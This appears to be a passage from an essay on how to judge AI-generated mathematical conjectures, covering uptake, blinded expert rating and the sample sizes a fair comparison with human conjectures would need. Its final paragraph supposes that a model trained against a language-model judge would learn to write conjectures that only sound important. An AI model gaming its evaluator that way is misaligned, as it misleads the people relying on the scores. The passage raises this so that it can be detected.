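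### Later uptake

The mathematician Bryan Birch has proposed a test for machine discoveries. As Das describes it, the machine must work without human intervention, uncover a concrete mathematical structure, and produce something important enough to "spark new research". The last condition is closest to what mathematicians mean by a fruitful conjecture.

Uptake is also the slowest measure and depends on many things besides quality. Mathematicians are more likely to notice a conjecture by a famous author or in a fashionable field. Uptake also depends on how long the conjecture stays open. If a model proves an important conjecture the next day, few people will write papers about attempts to prove it, while a less important one that stays open for decades may attract hundreds.

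Early signs predict uptake only weakly. Gangloff tried to predict which results in a paper later authors would cite. The features and the judge together had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for basic information such as whether a result was a theorem or a lemma and whether it appeared in the introduction.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare machine conjectures with human ones, since there is no absolute scale for a conjecture's value. The organisers could collect unpublished conjectures from mathematicians and ask models for conjectures in the same areas, based on the same background papers. Each participant should submit only a few, because a system that submitted thousands would probably include some good ones by luck, and the referees would have to search for them.

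The organisers should put all the conjectures into the same format, search the literature, and try to prove and refute each one within a published budget. The search for counterexamples should vary every quantity in the statement. Referees should see the results of these checks separately, because an impressive style could make up for a false claim in a single combined score.

Specialists who don't know where a conjecture came from would then rate its novelty, plausibility and significance. They should also say what they would learn from a proof and from a refutation. The organisers could mix in subtly false statements, dull variants and known theorems in unfamiliar notation to see how often the specialists misjudge them.

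The test would have to be fairly large. If specialists preferred one system's conjectures two to one, they would need to compare about 70 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level.

The organisers could also track later work on the conjectures by independent authors, comparing machine and human conjectures from the same field and year. They should publish all the conjectures at the start but keep the ratings private. Otherwise, mathematicians might work on the highly rated conjectures and make the ratings look more accurate than they were.

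Such a test would be too slow for training, so a company would have to use a substitute, such as a language-model judge. Goodhart's law would then apply, and the model might learn to write conjectures that merely sound important. If the company kept the specialists' ratings out of training, it could detect this, because the judge's scores would rise while the specialists' ratings stayed the same.
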